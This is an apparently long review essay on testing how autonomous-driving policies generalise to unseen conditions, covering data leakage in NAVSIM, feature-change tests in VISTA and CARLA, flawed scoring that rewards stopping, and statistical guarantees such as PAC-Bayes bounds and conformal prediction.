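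The condition also has to be new to every part of the system. In *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz*, Li, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to steer using the internal representations of a large language model. They trained it only in Town 5, and the car completed an average of 84% of each route in Town 1 and 94% in Town 2. But Li and colleagues acknowledge that the language model and the network that processes the sensor data had already been trained in every town. The result therefore shows only that the small network transfers to new towns, which doesn't establish that the whole system would.

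### When test places leak into training

Data leakage inflates a model's test results by giving it information during training that it would not usually have in use, according to *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025). Kieto (2026) gives an example in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*. Most of the recordings lasted 30 seconds. Kieto split those of left turns, right turns and straight driving separately, using the first 70% of each recording for training and the rest for validation. The validation images therefore show the same drives as the training images, a few seconds later. Kieto says that this tests unseen moments on familiar routes, and uses the results only to check how well the network fits its data.

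Leakage is harder to notice when the training and test drives were on different days. In *Don't Test Where You Trained*, Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) examined NAVSIM, the benchmark of recorded scenes that Xing and colleagues used to test retraining on similar failures. They found that 89.6% of the test scenes in its first version lie within 4 metres of a training scene. They then split the data by district, so that only 0.2% of test scenes overlapped with training while all four cities still appeared in both sets.

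To measure the effect, they trained each model once on the original division and once on the new one, then compared the two versions on 7,941 scenes that neither had trained on. The version trained on the original division had often trained on other drives through the same places, while the other had not. Scores are out of 100.

| Model | Trained on the original division | Trained on separate districts | Loss |
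|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 87.5 | 81.4 | 6.1 |
| Latent TransFuser | 81.0 | 77.2 | 3.8 |
| DrivoR | 93.2 | 89.7 | 3.4 |
| Ego-MLP, which has no sensors | 64.3 | 62.8 | 1.5 |

Ego-MLP cannot recognise a place, so its loss gives an idea of how much the other differences between the two training sets matter. The location of the losses is stronger evidence. DiffusionDrive lost 6.9 points where a training drive had passed within 5 metres in the same direction. Everywhere else it lost 0.7, which could be due to chance.

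The models trained on the original data also predicted roads hidden from every camera. DiffusionDrive mapped these hidden stretches with almost the same accuracy as visible ones, which it could do only if it had learned the layout from earlier drives.

An ordinary benchmark comparison would have missed most of this. When Poh and colleagues tested each version on its own test set, the three models with sensors lost only 2.1, 0.3 and 1.4 points, and Ego-MLP gained 2.3. The two test sets contain different scenes and differ in difficulty, so both versions have to be compared on the same scenes.

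This also casts some doubt on the results of Xing and colleagues. Their software retrieves stored failures partly by road layout, so some of its best matches may be earlier drives along the same street. The gain they measured could then come partly from reusing data from the same street rather than applying experience from similar streets.

A car that drives the same streets every day can reasonably use what it has learned about them, but developers cannot use its score on those streets as evidence of how it would drive on new ones.

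### Changing one, two or three features

Mallak and Maalouf, in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, describe driving environments by five features, such as season and weather. They train a policy in one environment and test it in others that differ in exactly one, two or three of these features, because a single average over many new conditions doesn't show which change made the policy perform worse.

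Mallak and Maalouf tested the policy in VISTA, a simulator that turns recordings of real drives into scenes a car can steer through freely. The policy received camera images and controlled the steering and throttle. The main training environment was a rural road with cars on a dry summer day. They ran 100 episodes in each test environment, each lasting up to 200 steps, or 6.7 seconds. The policy succeeded if no collision or other event ended the episode early.

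| Single change | Average drop in success |
|---|---|
| Rural to urban | 31.2% |
| Day to night | 31.0% |
| Summer to spring | 15.2% |
| Cars to animals | 10.3% |
| Summer to autumn | 9.6% |
| Dry to rain | 6.9% |

The small drop for rain probably comes from the wet road's appearance rather than its grip, since Mallak and Maalouf mention no change in friction. They also found an 84.6% drop from autumn to spring, but the only autumn policy they describe was trained on a single recording, so the amount of training data may have mattered as much as the season.

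The effects of several changes do not simply add up. If the changes to city and to night each removed 31% of successes independently, the two together would lower success by about 52%. The actual drop was 28.6%, slightly less than for either change alone. Going from spring to summer and from day to night together lowered success much more, by 81.0%, and replacing the cars with animals as well increased the drop to 82.6%.

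In Mallak and Maalouf's tests, one policy succeeded in 60.6% of episodes in the city by day, 84.8% at night, and 80.7% in rain. They suggest that street lighting may make edges easier to see in a city at night, but it seems unlikely that darkness and rain both make city driving so much easier. The recordings of the city on a dry day may instead contain more difficult streets. VISTA builds its scenes from real drives, so scenes recorded at a different time of day or in different weather may also show different streets.

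### Better image features and their computing time

The policies compared in the same study included a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across an image, and a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and learns how they relate to each other. Three other policies used a vision transformer on top of features from DINO, CLIP or BLIP-2, large networks already trained on huge collections of images. Mallak and Maalouf kept these networks fixed and trained only the part that drives.

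| Policy | Mean success in new environments | Success after three changes | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 40.4% | 39.2% | about 7 ms |
| Plain vision transformer | 57.2% | 49.4% | 17 ms |
| With DINO features | 84.0% | 85.3% | about 40 ms |
| With CLIP features | 86.4% | 89.2% | about 67 ms |
| With BLIP-2 features | 88.5% | 89.8% | 2,355 ms |

Pretrained features clearly helped, but DINO, CLIP and BLIP-2 were very likely trained on photographs of snow and of streets at night, so these conditions were "unseen" only for the part of the policy that drives.

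The simulator produced an image every 33 milliseconds, and only the policies without pretrained features could keep up. With BLIP-2, a car at 50 km/h would travel 33 metres while the policy made one decision. CLIP's success rate was only about 2 percentage points lower than BLIP-2's, and it was 35 times faster, so it seems a much better choice for a real car.

Mallak and Maalouf also report that going from five to 14 training recordings raised mean success by 11.8 points. But the five recordings came from spring and the 14 from summer. A policy trained on five summer recordings reached 52.4% mean success, so with the season held constant the gain was only 4.8 points.

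### Changing one thing on the same road

A better way to isolate a feature is to keep the road and traffic identical and change only that feature. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) does this with 100 pairs of short routes in CARLA. In each pair, one route has a standard CARLA scenario, such as roadworks, and the other has the same scenario with one alteration. Across seven driving models, the alterations lowered the success rate by 22.8% on average. A rule-based driver with full access to the simulator's data succeeded on 95.3% of the altered routes, so nearly all of them were possible to drive.

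For the four strongest models, the drop depended on what the alteration required of the car. A score combining driving quality and success rate fell by 7.2% when the car had to slow down for something unfamiliar, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian. It fell by 33.6% when the car had to steer around an unfamiliar obstacle, and by 53.6% when it needed a new kind of behaviour, such as waiting at a completely blocked road.

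Small changes to the scene showed what the models had learned. PlanT 2.0, which receives the exact position of every object, scored 100 at roadworks with the usual traffic cones, but 0 when the researchers removed the cones and left the large warning sign. TransFuser++'s score fell from 33 to 0 when they removed the sign. Each model had apparently learned to change lane in response to a particular object, not because something was blocking its lane. A test in a new CARLA town could easily miss this, because the roadworks there would normally have the same cones and signs.

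A small drop in driving score does not always mean that a model generalises well. TCP, the oldest of the seven models, lost only 0.8% of its score, but it had scored just 24.7 out of 100 on the familiar routes. Researchers therefore need to report the score as well as the drop.

### Driving on memory

A benchmark can only show how well a policy copes with unfamiliar traffic if the policy needs to react to traffic at all. Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, tested this by taking away DrivoR's view of the present scene and giving it stored views of the same place instead. Their version works as follows:

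1. The software runs the camera images from the training drives through DrivoR's vision network and stores the results, along with the car's position and heading.
2. During a test, it finds up to ten stored views from within 20 metres of the car, taking at most one from each earlier drive.
3. A small network compresses each view and adds where it was recorded relative to the car.
4. The planner chooses a path from these views, the car's present motion and the navigation command.

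The stored views show the road layout and perhaps how busy the place usually is, but not where other vehicles are now or whether a traffic light is red. The table gives each benchmark's main score out of 100. The benchmarks are scored differently, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Benchmark | Live cameras | Stored views | No views |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM, version 1 | 93.7 | 91.1 | 72.9 |
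| NAVSIM, version 2 | 46.7 | 45.0 | 28.3 |
| Bench2Drive | 61.0 | 34.7 | 11.6 |

On both versions of NAVSIM, the policy did almost as well without seeing the traffic. One reason is that the test starts in the middle of a human's drive. If the human was already braking for a red light, the car's speed and acceleration show this, and the policy only has to continue braking. The policy also drove more cautiously where traffic was likely to be dense, which avoided many collisions in the four seconds that its plan covers in version 1.

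Bench2Drive, a set of CARLA routes, is much harder to drive from memory. The test is closed-loop, and every route starts with the car standing still, so its initial motion provides no information. The success rate was 9.5% with stored views and 30.5% with live cameras.

A longer test does not by itself reveal a large difference between a policy with stored views and one with cameras. On HUGSIM, a closed-loop benchmark with mostly straight routes, episodes lasted up to 56 seconds, but the policies scored 32.2 with stored views and 36.4 with cameras. The difference was much larger in RealEngine, another simulator, when the test added road users that were not in the original recording. There, the scores were 28.1 with stored views and 53.8 with cameras.

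These results show that NAVSIM scores would hardly change if camera-based policies ignored traffic, not that the policies do ignore it. A high NAVSIM score is therefore weak evidence that a policy can respond to traffic, familiar or not.

Löwens and colleagues also considered whether DrivoR with live cameras does well because it has memorised the test places. They removed Pittsburgh from the model's training data and tested it there on NAVSIM version 2. Its score rose from 39.0 to 42.7, so they think memorisation is unlikely to be the main explanation.

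Poh and colleagues dispute this. When they removed Pittsburgh from the training data of DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser, both models lost about 11 points there but less than one point in the other cities. The model without sensors lost 3.3 points in Pittsburgh. They tested on recorded scenes, whereas half of Löwens and colleagues' test consists of computer-generated views from positions away from the recorded path, where memorised details may help less.

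The two experiments do not directly contradict each other, because neither group tested DrivoR on the recorded scenes after removing Pittsburgh. The evidence that memorising places raises scores on recorded scenes is strong, since it covers several models, including DrivoR. Whether it also raises scores on the computer-generated views is still an open question.

### How safety measures reward standing still

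Even without leakage, a test can rank policies badly if its score rewards a car for not moving. For example, a score based only on distance from other vehicles would rank a car that never leaves the stop line at a junction, 5 metres from the nearest passing traffic, above one that waits for a gap and turns safely but comes within 2.5 metres of another vehicle.

| Measure | Car that never moves | Car that turns safely |
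|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 0 | 0 |
| Inverse of the smallest distance (lower is better) | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Traffic infractions | 0 | 0 |
| Share of the test time completed | 100% | 100% |
| Share of the route completed | 0% | 100% |

Only the share of the route completed shows that the first car failed. Yildiz and colleagues measured collision risk as the inverse of the smallest distance, and the first car scores better on that measure than the car that turned safely. Mallak and Maalouf use "route completion" to mean the share of test time completed, so a car that stayed still for 6.7 seconds would probably count as a complete success.

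The share of the route completed has the opposite weakness, because a car can finish every route despite repeated collisions. CARLA's driving score is meant to address this by multiplying the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for infractions. In the older version that *LangProp* describes, each collision with a pedestrian multiplied the score by 0.5, each collision with a vehicle by 0.6, and each red light violation by 0.7. On a long route, these penalties soon lower the score more than further progress raises it.

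Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, worked out when a car should stop to get the best score. Let L be the length of the route in kilometres, x the share of it that the car completes, and I the average factor by which infractions multiply the score per kilometre. The expected score is then roughly

S(x) = 100 · x · I^(Lx).

The predicted score is highest after −1/ln(I) kilometres, however long the route is. For Zimmerlin and colleagues' model, I was about 0.43 and the routes averaged about 10.3 kilometres, so it should have stopped after 1.18 kilometres. The formula gives a score of about 4.2 at that point and 0.02 at the end of the route. In tests, the model scored 5.10 when made to stop after about 1.5 kilometres and 0.96 when it kept driving. The best policies on CARLA's public leaderboard completed no more than about 18% of the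 route, which suggests to Zimmerlin and colleagues that they all stopped early, deliberately or not.

Li and colleagues ran into the same problem on eight routes of several kilometres each. They compared LMDrive, an existing language-model driver that computes a new command only at every second step, with their faster version, which computes one at every step. LMDrive completed 12.7% of the route on average and got a driving score of 5.98, which the researchers say it achieved largely by standing still. The faster version completed 85.4% but got about half that score, 2.96, because it hit many vehicles and ran many red lights.

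On shorter routes, the faster version completed 94% of the distance, compared with 37% for LMDrive, but its collisions with other vehicles rose from 3.2 to 11.2 per kilometre. Route completion doesn't measure this danger, but counting collisions per kilometre can favour a car that drives only the easy first stretch and then stops.

CARLA has since changed its formula because stopping early had become a winning strategy. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* now define the penalty as

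P = 1 / (1 + Σ cⱼnⱼ),

where nⱼ is the number of infractions of type j and cⱼ is their severity. According to *Safety2Drive* (2025), the severity is 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.7 for hitting a vehicle and 0.4 for running a red light. If infractions occur at a constant rate and would add up to a over the whole route, the score is 100x/(1 + ax), which always rises as the car drives further.

Stopping can still raise the score if the infractions are concentrated in one part of the route. Suppose the car drives the familiar first half perfectly but would hit a pedestrian and a vehicle in the unfamiliar second half. Stopping halfway scores 50, and completing the route scores 100/2.7, or about 37. Stopping deserves the higher score here, provided that the car can stop somewhere safe.

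The scores that driving software uses internally can have the same flaw as test scores. DrivoR's planner rates its own candidate paths, and without live cameras it often chose a path on which the car never started moving. Löwens and colleagues instead made it choose the path with the most progress, which raised the Bench2Drive score with stored views from 26.6 to 34.7.

The success rate avoids the problem on routes that a competent driver can complete, because it counts a route only if the car finishes it without an infraction. But every failure counts the same, as *PlanT 2.0* (2025) points out, whether the car hits a traffic cone or a pedestrian. Researchers can report collisions of each type per kilometre alongside it, or use a score that also requires a minimum speed, as Jia and Li did.

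The choice of test situations also matters. Gerstenecker and colleagues include completely blocked roads, where the car has to stop, and roadworks in a neighbouring lane, where it should carry on as normal. A policy that always stops or never stops will therefore fail in one of the two situations.

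## Does training one policy on everything make comparison with past conditions unnecessary?

Many developers train a single large network on all their driving data and rely on it to handle new conditions without looking up similar past ones. In simulation, this works well for unfamiliar road layouts. The evidence is weaker for unfamiliar traffic rules, local driving habits and rare events. Few studies test the same network with and without this lookup.

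The argument for one broad policy is that varied enough training leaves few conditions that are new to it. *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* gives this some support, using two collections of recorded traffic. Policies trained on Waymo's more varied collection left the road less often in nuPlan's scenes than policies trained on nuPlan, while policies trained on nuPlan did notably worse in Waymo's scenes than policies trained on Waymo's collection.

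More data also helps, but with diminishing returns. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) summarises several driving studies in which performance improved as a power law of the amount of data. If ten times as much data halves the error, for example, halving it again takes a hundred times the original amount. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an earlier finding that adding rare scenarios helps more than adding random ones. But to find rare scenarios, developers have to compare new recordings with those they already have, so some explicit comparison is still necessary before training.

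### The comparison inside the network

A network trained on everything may still compare conditions internally. *TerraTransfer* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy by self-play, in which copies of one policy drive among each other in a simulator and learn by trial and error. The network reduces the road layout to one list of numbers and the surrounding traffic to another. Its final layers use both lists and the car's own motion to assign a probability to each action. The lists vary between scenes mainly along a few directions, with nine for the road and 13 for the traffic accounting for 80% of the variation.

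These numbers serve the same purpose as a condition vector, but they are learned during training. Two scenes with nearly the same numbers lead to nearly the same action, because the same layers process both. Xiong and colleagues measure how similarly the network treats two scenes by the cosine similarity between their lists of numbers, then train a second network to reproduce these similarities from camera images.

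The network can also interpolate without being programmed to. Its last layer gives each action a score, which is a weighted sum of the layer's inputs, and converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose the car can only go or wait, and this layer's inputs at a new junction are halfway between those at two familiar ones. If the car goes with probability 0.99 at one familiar junction and 0.2 at the other, the odds of going are 99 to 1 and 1 to 4. The scores at the new junction are also halfway between the familiar ones, so the odds of going there are the geometric mean of the familiar odds, about 5 to 1, which is a probability of 0.83.

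A network can respond to a new junction by blending the actions it learned at two familiar ones. The experience filter avoids this by blending models of traffic instead. However, the network's earlier layers can learn to represent the new junction as similar to one of the familiar ones, so the network can also switch abruptly between actions where its training showed that it should.

Xiong and colleagues trained their camera network on images from nuPlan and tested it on scenes reconstructed from another dataset, nuScenes, where it matched or beat earlier camera-based methods. But both datasets include Boston and Singapore, so the result doesn't show that the network would transfer to a new city.

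### Telling the policy which condition it is in

If two conditions look identical but call for different actions, a policy can get both right only if it has other information about which one it is in. Traffic law is the clearest case. *GeoDrive-Bench* (Ma, Xiao and Jiang, 2026) contains 5,053 multiple-choice questions about driving scenes from six countries, chosen because their answers depend on local rules. It tests vision-language models with and without the relevant rule in the prompt, and never names the country.

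One model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, correctly answered 97.0% of sign and signal recognition questions for the United States but only 16.4% for Japan. When given the relevant rule, its score for Japan rose to 82.4%. Japanese stop signs are inverted triangles, and the models often identified the shape without connecting it to the rule.

Ma and colleagues also removed the image for three of the models. The table gives the share of all questions answered correctly.

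| Model | Neither image nor rule | Image only | Rule only | Image and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-12B | 45.5% | 60.1% | 66.4% | 72.2% |
| InternVL3-8B | 48.5% | 61.0% | 65.5% | 77.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 47.2% | 58.8% | 64.6% | 77.7% |

All three models did better with the rule and no image than with the image and no rule. This may overstate the value of the local rule, because the test supplied the one that applied to each question. A car can get its country from satellite positioning, but it would still have to find the right rule. When the prompt contained the wrong rule, accuracy fell noticeably, because the models followed it without checking that it fitted the scene.

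Developers can also train the rules into the network itself. Ma and colleagues trained InternVL3-8B to give the same answers without the rule as it gave with it, which raised its accuracy without the rule from 61.0% to 77.3%. The test used quiz questions from the same six countries as the training, so it doesn't show how the model would do in a seventh country or whether a car would drive correctly. If a country changed its law, developers would have to retrain this model, whereas they could edit a written rule.

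### Training on Las Vegas alone

The best evidence for a single broad policy comes from simulation. In *TerraZero*, Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) trained five policies by self-play, each on a different set of maps: Waymo's, all of nuPlan's, nuPlan's American cities, Las Vegas alone, and five artificial towns from CARLA. Only the maps came from these sources. The simulator added random traffic, roadworks, crashed vehicles and jaywalking pedestrians, and varied how the vehicles handled and what the policy was rewarded for.

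They then tested each policy, without further training, on Waymo's scenes and in each of nuPlan's four cities. They scored the policies from 0 to 1 on realism, meaning how closely the simulated traffic resembled real traffic, and on safety. The policies' average scores across the five test locations ranged from 0.720 to 0.731 for realism and from 0.722 to 0.740 for safety. The policy trained only on Las Vegas did about as well in the other cities as the one trained on all of nuPlan.

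The test location affected the safety score far more than the training maps did. The average score was 0.54 in Las Vegas and 0.82 or 0.83 in the other nuPlan cities. The policy trained in Las Vegas had no real advantage there.

Even in Singapore, where traffic drives on the left, the policy trained on American cities scored 0.747 for realism, almost the same as the 0.748 scored by the policy whose training included Singapore. Wu and colleagues conclude that the American-trained policy had learned to follow lanes rather than keep to one side of the road.

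The tests leave out much of what makes a new city difficult. In the safety test, the other vehicles replay recordings, so no driver reacts when the car edges forward. In the realism test, the policy controls all the vehicles, so neither test measures how well it negotiates with local drivers. The policies also receive the exact position of everything nearby and need a detailed map of the lanes. With only about 100 scenes for each combination of policy and location, the tests could miss a difference of several percentage points in a single city.

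The simulator also gave all five policies the same kind of random traffic, so their training differed mainly in the maps. The result shows that one city's maps can be enough when the simulator varies everything else, but not that driving experience from one city is enough.

Experiments by Wang and colleagues support this reading. A policy trained to imitate Boston drivers reached its goal in 42% of simulated drives in Singapore. Self-play on Singapore's map raised this to 87–94%, but self-play in Boston helped much less. Their method keeps the policy close to the behaviour of Boston's drivers throughout training, whereas Wu and colleagues used no human driving and varied the simulation much more. Either difference could explain why training in one city transferred well for Wu and colleagues but poorly for Wang and colleagues.

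### When extra instructions make a policy worse

A policy can also receive an input that specifies what it should aim for. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compares five ways of training a policy by self-play on Waymo's maps. One policy had no extra input. For three others, the input set the reward weights, selected one of five driving styles, or set how random the actions should be.

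In their own method, the input assigns each car one of two roles. Half the cars drive normally, and half earn extra reward for making their three nearest neighbours less certain what to do. To measure a neighbour's uncertainty, the software runs its network five times with random parts switched off and compares the outputs. The cars that drive normally therefore practise in situations where they are uncertain what to do. In the tests, every car the policy controlled had the normal role.

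The score in the table is meant to be the percentage of drives that reach the goal without a collision. The policies were not trained on nuPlan or on Argoverse 2, another collection of recorded traffic.

| Extra input | Waymo | nuPlan | Argoverse 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.29 | 97.97 | 78.03 |
| Role | 99.41 | 99.12 | 82.39 |
| Driving style | 98.36 | 97.16 | 75.00 |
| Randomness | 98.33 | 95.67 | 76.92 |
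| Reward weights | 94.70 | 91.82 | 69.44 |

Only the policy given roles beat the one given no extra input. Marvi and colleagues explain that varied objectives usually make driving worse because the network has to learn incompatible behaviours. The worse driving may also be partly due to limited training, about nine hours on one modest processor. Xiong and colleagues also gave their policy its reward weights as an input, but trained it for 96 hours on 16 much faster processors, and it drove well. The results are also weak evidence about the effect of telling a policy that the road is icy, because that is a fact about the world rather than an objective.

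The higher transfer scores reflect the car reaching its goal more often, not driving more safely. On nuPlan, the policy with roles had a collision rate of 9.53%, compared with 9.61% for the policy without extra input. On Argoverse 2, the rates were 9.84% and 9.66%, respectively. If 9.53% of drives involved a collision, at most 90.47% were free of one, so the score of 99.12% must cover different drives or count collisions differently. The collision rate may include crashes after the car reached its goal. The other vehicles replayed recordings in these transfer tests too.

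It is also unclear how much the role input itself contributed. When Marvi and colleagues kept the extra reward but left out the role input, the score on Waymo fell from 99.41 to 99.18. The scores without the role input had a standard deviation of 0.30 over four training runs, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Driving models in new countries and rare situations

The British company Wayve makes the most ambitious claims for a single model on real roads. Its *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) reports that one model drove in 90 cities in 90 days without retraining. Wayve (2026) puts the total at more than 500 cities in Europe, North America and Japan within a year. Many of these cities were not entirely new to the model. According to Wayve's slides, 14% had no earlier data and 47% had a little data from partners.

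A count of cities also doesn't show how often a human had to take over. According to the trade publication Autonomous Vehicle International, an earlier Wayve model drove nearly as well in the United States as in Britain after training on 500 hours of American driving. So the model did use local data, though very little for a new country. Wang and colleagues take Wayve's results to mean that a large model can drive in cities similar to those in its training data, but still needs local recordings where traffic is distinctly different.

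*Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) tested six models on a new dataset of rare driving situations without training them on it. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 did best, with planned positions an average of 3.3 metres from the recorded ones, compared with 10.9 metres for an older model, UniAD. But its average score for choosing the right manoeuvre was 4.69, and scores between 3 and 5 correspond to ignoring an instruction or driving at the wrong speed.

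The paper concludes that models which reason in words generalise better, but AutoVLA also reasons in words and had the largest average position error (22.1 metres). Training data may matter more. *ReactBench-AD* (2026) describes a version of AutoVLA trained on NAVSIM, while the Alpamayo models learned mainly from NVIDIA's own recordings.

Alpamayo 1.5 can also work with another company's cameras. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) tested it, without retraining, on a Waymo benchmark of rare situations, which compares plans with paths that people have rated. Hand-written rules converted Waymo's images to the layout the model expects and adapted its plans to Waymo's vehicle. With an added controller that varies how much the model relies on its reasoning, it scored 8.135, slightly above the best published result of 8.079. But the controller was trained on 120 of the benchmark's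 rated scenes, so the complete system had some data from the new condition.

Smaller models transfer much less reliably. Fang and colleagues trained SparseDrive on Boston alone and tested it in three districts of Singapore, with and without their online adaptation method.

| Test location | Collision rate without adaptation | With adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.01% | not tested |
| Holland Village | 0.51% | 0.47% |
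| One-North | 0.45% | 0.25% |
| Queenstown | 0.10% | 0.06% |

A new district can cause problems even in a city the policy was trained on. Poh and colleagues trained SparseDrive on both Boston and Singapore, but tested it in districts left out of training. Its collision rate was 0.79%, compared with 0.08% for the usual split of the data, although the test scenes also differed. Both experiments used nuScenes, which has only about 1,000 short scenes, so a much larger and more varied collection might still solve the problem.

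### What explicit comparison offers

Explicit comparison needs far less data. The experience filter can produce a policy from two or three junctions, while the policy of Xiong and colleagues drove more than 2.4 billion simulated kilometres. Simulated driving is easy to generate, but it helps only if the simulator represents the condition correctly. If nobody knows how drivers at a particular kind of junction respond when a car edges out, a few recorded encounters may be the best evidence available.

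A car could also store the filter's weights with every decision, so that after a collision investigators could see which past drives had influenced the car's decisions. If a sensor had been faulty on one of those drives, developers could delete that drive's data and recompute the policy. To remove the same drive from a trained network, they would usually have to retrain it. The stored weights would not show, however, whether it was sensible to use those drives.

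The main weakness of explicit comparison is that people usually choose the features and may leave out one that matters, such as low sun. A network that receives the whole camera image can learn to use features nobody named, but it can also learn the wrong ones, such as the cones and signs that some models relied on at roadworks. A reviewer can at least check a written list of features and notice that low sun is missing.

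Developers can combine training with comparison to past conditions. For example, the software of Xing and colleagues searches its stored failures using features that a network learned. Engineers don't have to choose the features by hand, and the software still keeps a record of what it borrowed, but they may find it hard to say why two scenes count as similar.

### An experiment that would settle it

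To find out whether comparison adds anything, researchers would have to use the same data and the same network with and without the comparison step. *RoCA* (2025) comes close to this test by adding a Gaussian process, which predicts from similarity to known cases, to an existing planner called VAD. The table gives the average distance between the planned and recorded positions, and the collision rate.

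| Version | Distance | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original planner | 0.91 m | 0.39% |
| Trained with the Gaussian process, but drives without it | 0.76 m | 0.24% |
| Drives on the path from the Gaussian process | 0.64 m | 0.18% |

Training with the Gaussian process accounted for most of the reduction in collisions, and using it to choose the path accounted for a smaller part. But the test scenes were ordinary ones from nuScenes, and Poh and colleagues cite an earlier finding that about 85% of the dataset's usual test locations overlap with training locations. The comparison step may therefore have benefited from earlier drives along the same streets. In a separate test, the system with the Gaussian process transferred to a new city better than the original planner, without any adaptation there.

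A better experiment would train and test three versions of the same network. One would receive no extra scenes, one would receive the most similar scenes from the training data, and one would receive scenes picked at random. The random version is necessary because extra input can change a model's driving regardless of its content, as Jia and Li found with irrelevant text. Each version would need to be trained separately so that it could learn to use or ignore any extra scenes.

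The researchers would test all three in districts absent from the training drives, with traffic that reacts to the car, and on combinations and values of features left out of training. They would repeat every test with 1%, 10% and 100% of the data. If broad training makes comparison unnecessary, the advantage of the matched version should disappear as the data grow. If the advantage persists with all the data, but only in conditions beyond the known range, developers would know that a store of past drives is still worth keeping for those conditions.

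The test would need about 3,200 independent drives per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 90% to 92% at the usual 5% significance level. The researchers would also have to train each version several times, because Marvi and colleagues' scores varied between training runs by more than some of the differences they were trying to measure.

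## What can tests prove about conditions that were never tested?

A test gives direct evidence only about the conditions in it. To extend the result to other conditions, developers must assume something about how the two are related, usually that both are drawn from the same distribution. With that assumption, they can use statistics to put an upper limit on the average crash rate in new conditions. For a condition unlike any in the test, the assumption is in doubt, and repeating the same test doesn't make it more reliable.

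### How many clean runs are enough?

If a car crashes with probability p in each independent run, the chance of n runs without a crash is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so that is the 95% upper limit on the crash rate after n runs without a crash. Yildiz and colleagues did 101 runs at each kind of junction. Even if no run had ended in a crash, the upper limit for each kind would be about 3%.

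Showing that the crash rate at one kind of junction is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a crash, or about 540,000 for all 18 kinds. Testing 18 kinds doesn't increase the number of runs needed for each, as long as the developers call the car safe only if it passes at all of them, because the car has at most a 5% chance of passing at a kind of junction where its crash rate is above the limit.

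A good policy would probably fail this test. A policy that crashes once in 100,000 runs has a tenth of the allowed crash rate, but it would still crash about five times on average in 540,000 runs, and its chance of not crashing at all is about 0.5%. If developers allow one crash per junction, they need about 47,000 runs at each, and this policy would still have only about a 21% chance of passing at all 18 junctions.

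The runs also have to be independent. If developers make 30,000 runs by slightly varying 300 recorded traffic scenes, they may learn little more than they would from 300 runs, for which the limit is 1%.

### What an average can hide

Developers could instead test a random sample of the junctions the car meets in normal use. Suppose one junction in 1,000 has a blocked view and aggressive drivers. The car crashes there once in 100 turns and never crashes anywhere else, so its overall rate is one in 100,000. A sample of 30,000 turns would include only about 30 at such junctions, and there is a 74% chance that none would end in a crash. If none did, the developers would conclude, correctly, that the average rate is below one in 10,000. But a passenger whose car turns at such a junction twice a day would have a 50% chance of a crash within five weeks.

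The number of conditions tested matters as well as the number of runs. Suppose developers leave out each of the 18 kinds of junction in turn, borrow a policy from the rest, and find that it drives safely every time. However many runs they make at each junction, they have tried the borrowing method on only 18 conditions. The 95% upper limit on the share of new kinds of junction where it fails is about 15%. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 kinds without a failure, and 1% would take 299. These figures are optimistic, because the 18 trials share most of their training data.

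### A guarantee for new environments

Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, adapted a result from learning theory to limit how often a robot fails, on average, in environments it has never met. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". The method works as follows:

1. Before collecting data, developers choose a prior P₀, a probability distribution over possible policies.
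2. They run the policies in N sampled training environments and give each run a cost between 0 and 1, for example 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise.
3. They choose a new distribution P that has a low average cost but stays close to P₀. The robot picks its policy at random from P.

With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training environments,

C(P) ≤ Ĉ(P) + √{ [KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)] / 2N }.

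C(P) is the expected cost in new environments and Ĉ(P) is the average cost in training. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far P has moved from the prior and penalises a choice that fits the training environments too closely. If the prior gives 50 policies equal probability and the developers choose one, KL is ln 50, or about 3.9. With 1,000 environments and δ = 0.01, the square root is about 0.08, so a policy that collided in 5% of training environments would collide in at most 13% of new ones.

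Majumdar and colleagues used a tighter form of this bound for their results. In one of their simulations, a small wheeled robot with a distance sensor drove among 20 to 40 cylinders, using 50 candidate steering rules. They estimated the true success rate from 100,000 further environments.

| Training environments | Guaranteed success | Estimated true success |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82.2% | 91.3% |
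| 1,000 | 87.9% | 91.2% |
| 10,000 | 90.4% | 91.7% |

The guarantee comes close to the true rate, but the robot still hits something in about one environment in 12. Guaranteeing less than one collision in 10,000 environments with 95% confidence would take about 135,000 environments under the tighter bound, assuming 50 candidate policies and no collisions in training. A policy fixed beforehand would need 30,000 clean runs. More are needed here because the developers choose the policy and assess it on the same data.

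The researchers also tested the method on a 75-gram drone. After training in 1,000 simulated environments, it had a guaranteed success rate of 88.6%, and it succeeded in 18 of 20 flights around real obstacles in new arrangements. Twenty flights are too few to confirm the guarantee, since 18 successes are compatible with any true rate from about 68% to 99%. The flights also did not test perception, because the drone had no obstacle sensor and relied on simulated readings from a motion-capture system that tracked the obstacles.

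### A guarantee for each prediction

Conformal prediction puts a limit on the error of a single prediction. Suppose a car's software predicts where an oncoming vehicle will be in one second, and developers record 99 of its errors. The 95th smallest is 1.8 metres. If the next error comes from the same source, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so there is a 95% chance that it is at most 1.8 metres. The planner can keep an extra 1.8 metres away from the predicted position. This works for any prediction network, but a less accurate one needs a larger margin.

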